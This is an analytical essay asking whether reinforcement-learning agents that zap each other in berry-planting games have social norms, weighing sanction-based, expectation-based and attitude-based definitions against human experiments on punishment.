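Suppose a group of agents zaps gray agents more often than red ones per opportunity, even when no food is nearby, and most members take part and agree on whom to target. This would count as a norm under Axelrod's definition, which requires only that agents usually act in a certain way and are often punished when they don't. Other definitions also depend on why the agents punish, what they expect of one another, or whether they regard the conduct as wrong, and a log of zaps may not be enough to establish these.

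### Sanctioning as a convention

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account on which a pattern of sanctioning is enough for a norm. It calls a behavior normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. Under the formal version, Definition 9, picking *a* over *a*′ in a context *c* is normative if there is at least one convention of generic scope for approving of *a*, disapproving of *a*′, or both. For example, in a mostly red berry field, planting red would be normative if agents throughout the group conventionally zapped those who planted green.

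Leibo and colleagues call a pattern "conventional" if people reproduce it because of what the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls the weight of precedent. For example, people answer the phone with "hello" because others do, and another word would work just as well. Leibo and colleagues test for this by imagining that someone edits a person's memory. If every memory of people saying "hello" became one of people saying "duck duck duck", the person should start to say that instead, and the more memories we edited, the more likely the switch should be.

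Definition 9 requires the sanctioning to be conventional, but the conduct itself need not be. Good woodworking can be normative because other people praise it, even though woodworkers do it so their furniture will hold together. Fitting nuts to standard bolts is a convention but not a norm, because nobody needs to punish a person whose nut doesn't fit.

There is some evidence that people learn how to sanction from precedent. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to 17 violations, such as swearing at a daycare. The participants then saw how other people had reacted to 22 violations. Each group saw one main reaction, either gossip, avoidance or a rude remark, in 15 of the 22 cases. Afterwards, participants chose that reaction more often than they had before,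 although none of the original 17 violations had appeared among the examples. The choices were hypothetical, so it is unclear how much people's actual behaviour would change.

A convention has generic scope if it extends across a large group of people who mostly don't know each other. A family's habit of making everyone wash their hands on coming home has narrow scope, and Leibo and colleagues explain such habits by the history of the relationship. Sixteen agents that have trained together for millions of steps don't fit clearly into either category. They have met many times, but they also make up their entire society, and agents of the same color look alike in the berry game, so they may treat each other much as strangers would.

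It is also unclear how many members of a group must take part in a pattern of sanctions for it to count as a norm. In the 2024 theory, a convention is generic if everyone helps to reproduce it, and the probability of a joint pattern is the product of the members' probabilities of playing their parts. If sixteen agents each play their part 95 percent of the time, all of them do so together only 44 percent of the time. Requiring everyone to take part is too strict for punishment, since one zap is often enough. The March 2026 version of the theory, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, requires only that a large enough fraction of the population classify conduct in compatible ways.

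CNM agents fit the definition fairly well. They earn pseudoreward for punishing what the group has punished before, so precedent sustains the pattern, and Leibo and colleagues call the learned classifier compatible with their view. Researchers could carry out the memory edit by swapping red and green in the record that trains the classifiers. If the agents then punished the opposite color, their sanctioning would be conventional in the required sense. Once the classifier is frozen, however, the same edit would change nothing, so precedent would no longer sustain the rule even though the rule came from it.

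The first of the theory's two conjectures about populations that have norms is that they will tend to keep them, because each sanction discourages violations and adds to the precedent for sanctioning. In CNM groups, however, returns rose and then fell quickly when the classifiers kept learning from new precedents. This shows that following precedent can be unstable, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, because these agents are much simpler than the actors in the theory.

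The second conjecture is that newcomers will adopt existing norms because they see others sanctioning. This assumes that newcomers recognize which acts are sanctions. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with an Inuit group in northern Canada. She misunderstood repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to use stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood.

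### Signals and built-in penalties

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* defines a sanction as information from other people that changes what an actor is likely to do. Whether a sanction expresses approval or disapproval is a convention that the actor learns, as Briggs had to learn what her hosts' disapproval looked like. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister loses nothing and never finds out, but your friend may come to expect different conduct from prime ministers.

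Being frozen by a zap, by contrast, is bad for a hungry agent whatever conventions its group has. In the 2026 theory, the studies by Köster and colleagues and by Vinitsky and colleagues are grouped with rational-choice theories, in which sanctions work by changing the payoffs of a game. Its objection to such theories is that modelers have to choose these payoffs and that small changes can alter the result. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulations, for example, the size of the bonus determined whether agents learned to punish.

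The theory avoids this problem by starting with actors that already have a culture, in the form of a language model trained on human text. As a result, it explains less about where culture came from. Networks that start from scratch can help answer that question, though a built-in penalty may be hard to avoid while no signal has a meaning yet.

A zap's built-in penalty doesn't disqualify it as a sanction, because the 2024 theory counts physical harm as a sanction and the 2026 version counts imprisonment. It matters more whether a zap affects agents that only see it happen. In both versions, remembering that someone else met with disapproval should make an actor less likely to do the same thing and more likely to disapprove of it in others.

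CNM agents do only the second of these. They learn whom to zap from the public record, but they learn to plant mainly by being zapped themselves. Suppose we made one agent immune to zaps from the start of training and still gave it the full record. It would probably eat and never plant, while zapping others that did the same. If it planted instead, despite gaining nothing from it, that would be good evidence that zaps had conveyed disapproval as well as imposing a penalty.

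Leibo and colleagues could reply that this asks too much. They don't deny that incentives matter, and they accept that their theory could be restated in terms of reward, though they think the restatement would be needlessly complicated. On that view, a zap can stand in for disapproval in a model of how enforcement spreads. This seems reasonable, as long as nobody takes the model as evidence that the agents understand zaps as disapproval.

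### A cost and a message

Other researchers reserve the word "sanction" for acts that convey disapproval. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Counter-Reaction* (Andrighetto, Conte and Giardini, 2010) distinguishes revenge, punishment and sanction by what the person reacting believes and wants. Punishment makes the target worse off in order to deter it, while a sanction also signals that the target broke a rule. By these definitions, a zap would normally be a punishment.

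*Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the difference matters. Groups of four people in Spain played 30 rounds of a public goods game, with contributions of up to 20 tokens each. In rounds 11 to 20, some groups could punish, which took 1 unit from the punisher and 3 from the target. Others could send a message saying how much people should contribute and why, and a third set could do both. The table gives average contributions per person.

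| | Punishment only | Message only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–10, before the change | 6.25 | 8.33 | 8.23 |
| Rounds 16–20 | 10.65 | 9.90 | 14.46 |
| Rounds 21–30, with neither available | 3.75 | 5.05 | 9.08 |

People who could only punish did so more than five times as often as people who could also send messages, but they contributed less. A researcher who counted punishments would again have wrongly concluded that the group that punished more had the stronger norm.

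However, besides signalling that someone had broken a rule, the message named an amount, which helps people coordinate, and senders could choose a threat of consequences as one of their reasons. The differences between groups in rounds 16 to 20 were only weakly significant (p = 0.07). Still, the results are consistent with other evidence that people look for a message in punishment. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the target to work as well as one that does, if it communicates something.

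In the games, the altar comes closest to such a message because it displays the approved color. But the software displays that color, and an agent that fires its beam cannot add a reason.

### Expectations and attitudes

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms by what people expect of each other. As Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) explain in *Human and nonhuman norms*, a social norm on her account is a rule that people prefer to follow provided they believe that most of the people who matter to them follow it (an empirical expectation) and that most of those people think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). A review of her book *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews emphasizes that this preference is conditional. Someone who would clean a river whatever others did or thought would not be following a social norm.

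This definition doesn't include sanctions, although people who hold normative expectations often punish. The CNM classifier doesn't capture these expectations, because it predicts what others will punish, not what they think people ought to do. A driver may know that police in a town fine out-of-state cars without believing that the residents think such cars should stay away.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished between external and internal points of view on rules. An outside observer could record that cars usually stop at red lights and that drivers who run them often get into trouble. From the internal point of view, a red light is a reason to stop, and it justifies criticizing anyone who doesn't, including oneself. Hart also pointed out that a gunman can oblige you to hand over your money without giving you an obligation to do so. A log of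 zaps records only what an outside observer could see, and an agent that cleans only to avoid being zapped is more like the gunman's victim than like a driver who accepts the traffic rules.

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define norms by attitudes alone. A group has a norm if a significant share of its members judge that people should act in a certain way, and a significant share know that others judge this too. The norm can exist even if members don't follow it or punish those who break it. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* similarly defines norms as commonly known standards based on widely shared views about how members ought to behave.

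Andrews and colleagues object that definitions like Bicchieri's require too much sophisticated thinking. Most developmental psychologists believe that children can't attribute beliefs to others until they are about four and a half, so younger children couldn't have norms in her sense. Researchers also agree that queuing is a norm but disagree about why people queue, which suggests we can identify a norm before we know the psychology behind it. Andrews and colleagues therefore define normative regularities as patterns of conformity that a community maintains socially, through rewards as well as punishments.

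Sanction-based theorists also reply that people often can't say what rule they are enforcing. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* calls such norms implicit and gives the example of how close to stand during a conversation. People from the same culture agree on who is standing too close, but few could give the distance, and many never think about it. If a norm required an explicit judgment, conversational distance wouldn't be governed by one. Someone who thinks norms require attitudes could answer that feeling uneasy when a stranger stands too close is already a kind of attitude, but then it is less clear why a trained network couldn't have something similar.

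The accounts differ most clearly on unusual groups. The table shows what each account seems to imply about whether such a group has a norm.

| Group | Conventional sanctioning | Mutual expectations | Shared judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents punish for a bounty | Not if the bounty alone sustains the punishment | Only if they also believe that others think they ought to comply | Only if they also judge the conduct wrong |
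| Agents attack whatever is unfamiliar | Not unless they learn from precedent whom to attack | No | No |
| Nobody breaks the rule, so nobody punishes | Yes, if members would punish a violation | Yes, if members hold the expectations | Yes, if members hold the judgment |
| Everyone enforces the rule and nobody likes it | Yes | Yes, if they believe that others think they ought to comply | Only if they judge that they should obey anyway |

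### Agents that punish for a bounty

In the poisonous-berry game, an agent earns a bounty for hitting a marked neighbor. The agents' punishments are selective and widespread, but they aren't conventional under the theory of appropriateness, because they depend on the bounty rather than on precedent. If we erased every memory of earlier punishments, the agents would learn to punish again from the bounty, and if we removed the bounty, precedent would give them no reason to continue.

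Leibo and colleagues argue that people sanction for many reasons, including to show which group they belong to, and that onlookers learn the same lesson about what to do whatever the reason. A sanction-based theorist might reply on these grounds that the motive doesn't matter, but among humans, paying people to sanction seems to change what onlookers learn.

In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) gave one player 20 dollars to keep or split equally with a second player, and a third player could take 5 or 10 dollars from the first. The first player shared less often when they knew the third would earn a bonus for punishing than when there was no punisher. In a version with repeated rounds, unpaid punishers punished 51 percent of players who kept the money and 8 percent of those who split it, while paid punishers punished 72 and 23 percent. Paid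 punishers were less selective in relative terms, but the gap between their two rates was slightly larger, at 49 points instead of 43. Players therefore had slightly more financial reason to share when the punisher was paid, yet they shared less, starting in the first round, before a paid punisher had punished anyone.

In another version, the software punished everyone who kept the money and nobody who shared it, so the first player ended up with 10 dollars either way. Sharing became more common over eight rounds, but people who thought the punisher was paid never shared as much as the others. The difference disappeared only when participants were told that punishers could not punish anyone who shared. Alam and Rai conclude that paying punishers makes punishment a less clear signal of their motives and of the norm. Similarly, MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes a model in which observers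 judge the punisher as well as the rule, so different people can learn different things from the same punishment.

The agents in the berry game respond only to the points they lose when punished, so a bounty for punishing can't obscure any message the punishment conveys. The bounty is therefore harmless in the simulation, but the fact that agents respond only to lost points is also a reason to doubt that the punishment conveyed a message.

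A better reply is that payment can be part of a larger convention. In medieval Iceland, private citizens enforced the law, and a victim too weak to collect a fine could sell the right to someone stronger. The buyer may have wanted only the money, but Icelanders still treated the act as an offense because they accepted the courts. In the berry game, nothing the agents do or remember can change what counts as an offense.

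The CNM also gives agents a pseudoreward for punishing, but which acts they are rewarded for punishing depends on what the group has punished. CNM agents can therefore pass the test of precedent even though they punish for a reward. They would still fail Hart's test, because nothing in the design makes them treat the rule as a standard for their own conduct.

### Agents that attack the unfamiliar

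A group could also punish selectively because its members dislike anything unusual. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suspects that much human enforcement works this way. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), she divides normative behavior into compliance, enforcement and commentary (saying what people ought to do). She argues that compliance and enforcement can rest on simple processes that people share with many animals. People and animals tend to like what they have encountered often and to find unexpected events unpleasant. Familiar conduct therefore makes people feel good and act in a friendly way, while unfamiliar conduct has the opposite effect. As a result, people reward common behavior and punish uncommon behavior, even if they have no rule in mind and don't intend to change what anyone does.

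In studies of "normative protest", a child watches an adult do something with an object, then watches a puppet do something different. Three-year-olds often object, saying things like "No, it does not go like this!" Many researchers take this as a sign that children understand norms. Heyes points out that the children have seen the adult's action only once, from one person, with no sign that anyone else does it or approves of it. They may dislike the surprise and have learned that saying "no" and "must" makes others stop. If so, they should protest less as the puppet's action becomes more familiar, and they should even protest against the adult's version if they have earned rewards for doing the opposite. No one had run these tests when she proposed them.

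In *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, Monsó and Moore (2023) ask whether compliance and enforcement are enough to make behavior normative. If so, many simple animals will qualify, which Monsó and Moore find implausible. They mention female fruit flies that watch other females choose a mate and then prefer males of the same color, which can create local traditions. If commentary is necessary, animals can't have norms by definition, since they have no language. Monsó and Moore also distinguish "I do not like your behavior" from "Your behavior is inappropriate", because only the second appeals to a standard beyond the speaker. A zap from an agent that dislikes surprises would express at most the first.

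In her reply, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2023), Heyes accepts that animals can have norms. What she calls implicit normativity requires both compliance and enforcement, and nothing more. The flies don't seem to qualify, since they don't enforce their preference. Vervet monkeys would qualify if residents got newcomers to adopt the local diet by rewarding them for it or punishing them for eating something else. The residents wouldn't have to know that their diet was typical of the group.

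Andrews and colleagues use an even more permissive definition. Mormon crickets march in swarms and eat those that fall out of line, and the definition counts this as a normative regularity. Andrews and colleagues deliberately accept this result so that researchers don't exclude possible norms before studying them. The theory of appropriateness would exclude the crickets, because precedent isn't why they eat stragglers.

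A trained agent's network may respond in odd ways to something it has rarely seen, even though the agent has no built-in dislike of surprises. Among the CNM results, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for why agents zapped gray agents early in training, because many agents were probably gray then. It is a more serious problem for the results on the second most common color, which is by definition rarer than the dominant one. An agent that zapped whatever it saw least often would zap planters of the second color more than planters of the dominant one, and a researcher could mistake this for a group defending its convention.

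To tell whether trained residents are reacting to an unfamiliar color or following precedent, researchers could surround them with scripted green planters and scripted neighbors that constantly zap those planters, and let the residents keep learning. The residents should gradually stop reacting if they were responding to the unfamiliar color, but the zaps they see should keep them punishing if they were following precedent.

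### A rule that nobody breaks

If everyone obeys a rule, there may be no punishment to observe. This seems to favor definitions based on expectations or attitudes, which can exist even when nobody is punished. Punishment may also be rare when people do break rules. In a study by Désilets and colleagues, participants in Quebec initially chose to do nothing in 73 percent of cases. Heyes cites naturalistic experiments in Western populations in which bystanders seldom accepted a personal loss to punish someone when nobody was watching. She suggests that laboratory games exaggerate people's willingness to punish because the experimenter is always watching.

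The sanction-based reply is that a pattern of sanctioning is a disposition. Leibo and colleagues define conventions by the probability that an actor would respond in a certain way to a certain observation, and that probability can be high even if the observation never occurs. Approval also counts as a sanction, so a group that praises people who clean can maintain the rule without anyone breaking it. However, the formal test edits the actor's relevant memories, so the actor must have at least one. A population in which nobody remembers or has heard of a sanction therefore falls outside the definition, unless its members' network weights encode the disposition.

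A rule may not need a history of punishment. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) told participants about Glerks, imaginary island creatures for whom purple berries are poisonous. Participants imagined being Glerk parents and wrote what they would tell their child. The next participants learned about the island only from one of these messages and wrote their own, and so on for four generations. The study also tested other dangers, such as rivers and caves, with 90 people in each generation for each danger.

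Over the generations, more of the messages said only "Don't eat the purple berries" and left out the poison. Participants also rated, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that Glerks were forbidden to do the dangerous thing and that Glerks were punished for it. Agreement that it was forbidden rose from 3.48 among people who read only the original text, which mentioned neither rules nor punishment, to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks were punished rose from 3.21 to 3.82, just past the midpoint of 3.5. Partington and colleagues attribute the change to two weak biases, teachers' preference for brevity and learners' tendency to take a bare instruction as a rule.

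In the Glerk study, a prohibition led people to expect punishment, whereas in the poisonous-berry game punishment taught agents to avoid the berries. If a prohibition can give rise to a norm, punishment may be a consequence of the norm rather than what makes it a norm. A sanction-based theorist could reply that the study shows only how people come to believe in a rule. The participants never had a chance to punish anyone, and their average expectation of punishment was mild. Under the theory of appropriateness, the Glerks would have a norm once they began to disapprove of those who ate the berries. The two views may not differ much in practice, since people who think an action is forbidden and punishable will probably disapprove when they see it.

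The disagreement is easier to settle for agents because researchers can stage a violation, but this only works if they accept a disposition to punish as evidence. If the residents ignored the violator, the group would have a habit under the sanction-based account. Bicchieri and Brennan and colleagues could still argue that it had a norm, but to support this they would need to measure what the agents expected or judged, and researchers have no accepted way to do that with networks like these.

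### A rule that everyone enforces and nobody likes

A CNM group could settle on blue berries even though none of its members prefers them. If members zap anyone who plants another color because the group has done so before, planting blue is normative under Definition 9. Leibo and colleagues accept this kind of result, stressing that norms are often arbitrary and noting that appropriateness can stabilize bad behavior as well as good. They also describe how it could happen among people. Someone may share an angry post about a transgression mainly to show loyalty to a group, and when many people do this, they create the illusion that everyone agrees.

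Bicchieri's account can also allow for such norms, because expectations can be wrong. Suppose that everyone in an office stays until seven, hates it, and frowns at anyone who leaves at five. If each person believes that the others think staying late is right, and would not stay otherwise, then on Bicchieri's account they have a social norm. Brennan and colleagues would say that they only believe they have one, since almost nobody thinks that people should stay.

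Much depends on what "nobody likes" means. An agent that gets more reward from red berries could, in principle, still judge that everyone should plant blue, just as a person may dislike paying taxes and still think that people should pay them. On Hart's account, people can accept a rule as a standard out of habit, long-term self-interest or a wish to do as others do, without being fond of it. Every agent also gets more reward from an all-blue field than from an even mix of colors, so each has a reason to support the rule even though it would have chosen another color.

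CNM agents at least keep tastes and disapproval separate. The reward for berries gives each agent its tastes, and the classifier, which has no access to those tastes, labels some conduct as disapproved. The label could count as a crude normative judgment that the agents would largely share. But an agent doesn't apply the label to itself, so it can keep punishing others for something it does whenever it can avoid punishment. An agent that also lost pseudoreward for conduct it would punish in others would be closer to what Hart described, although the designer would then have built in something like guilt as well as the motive to punish.
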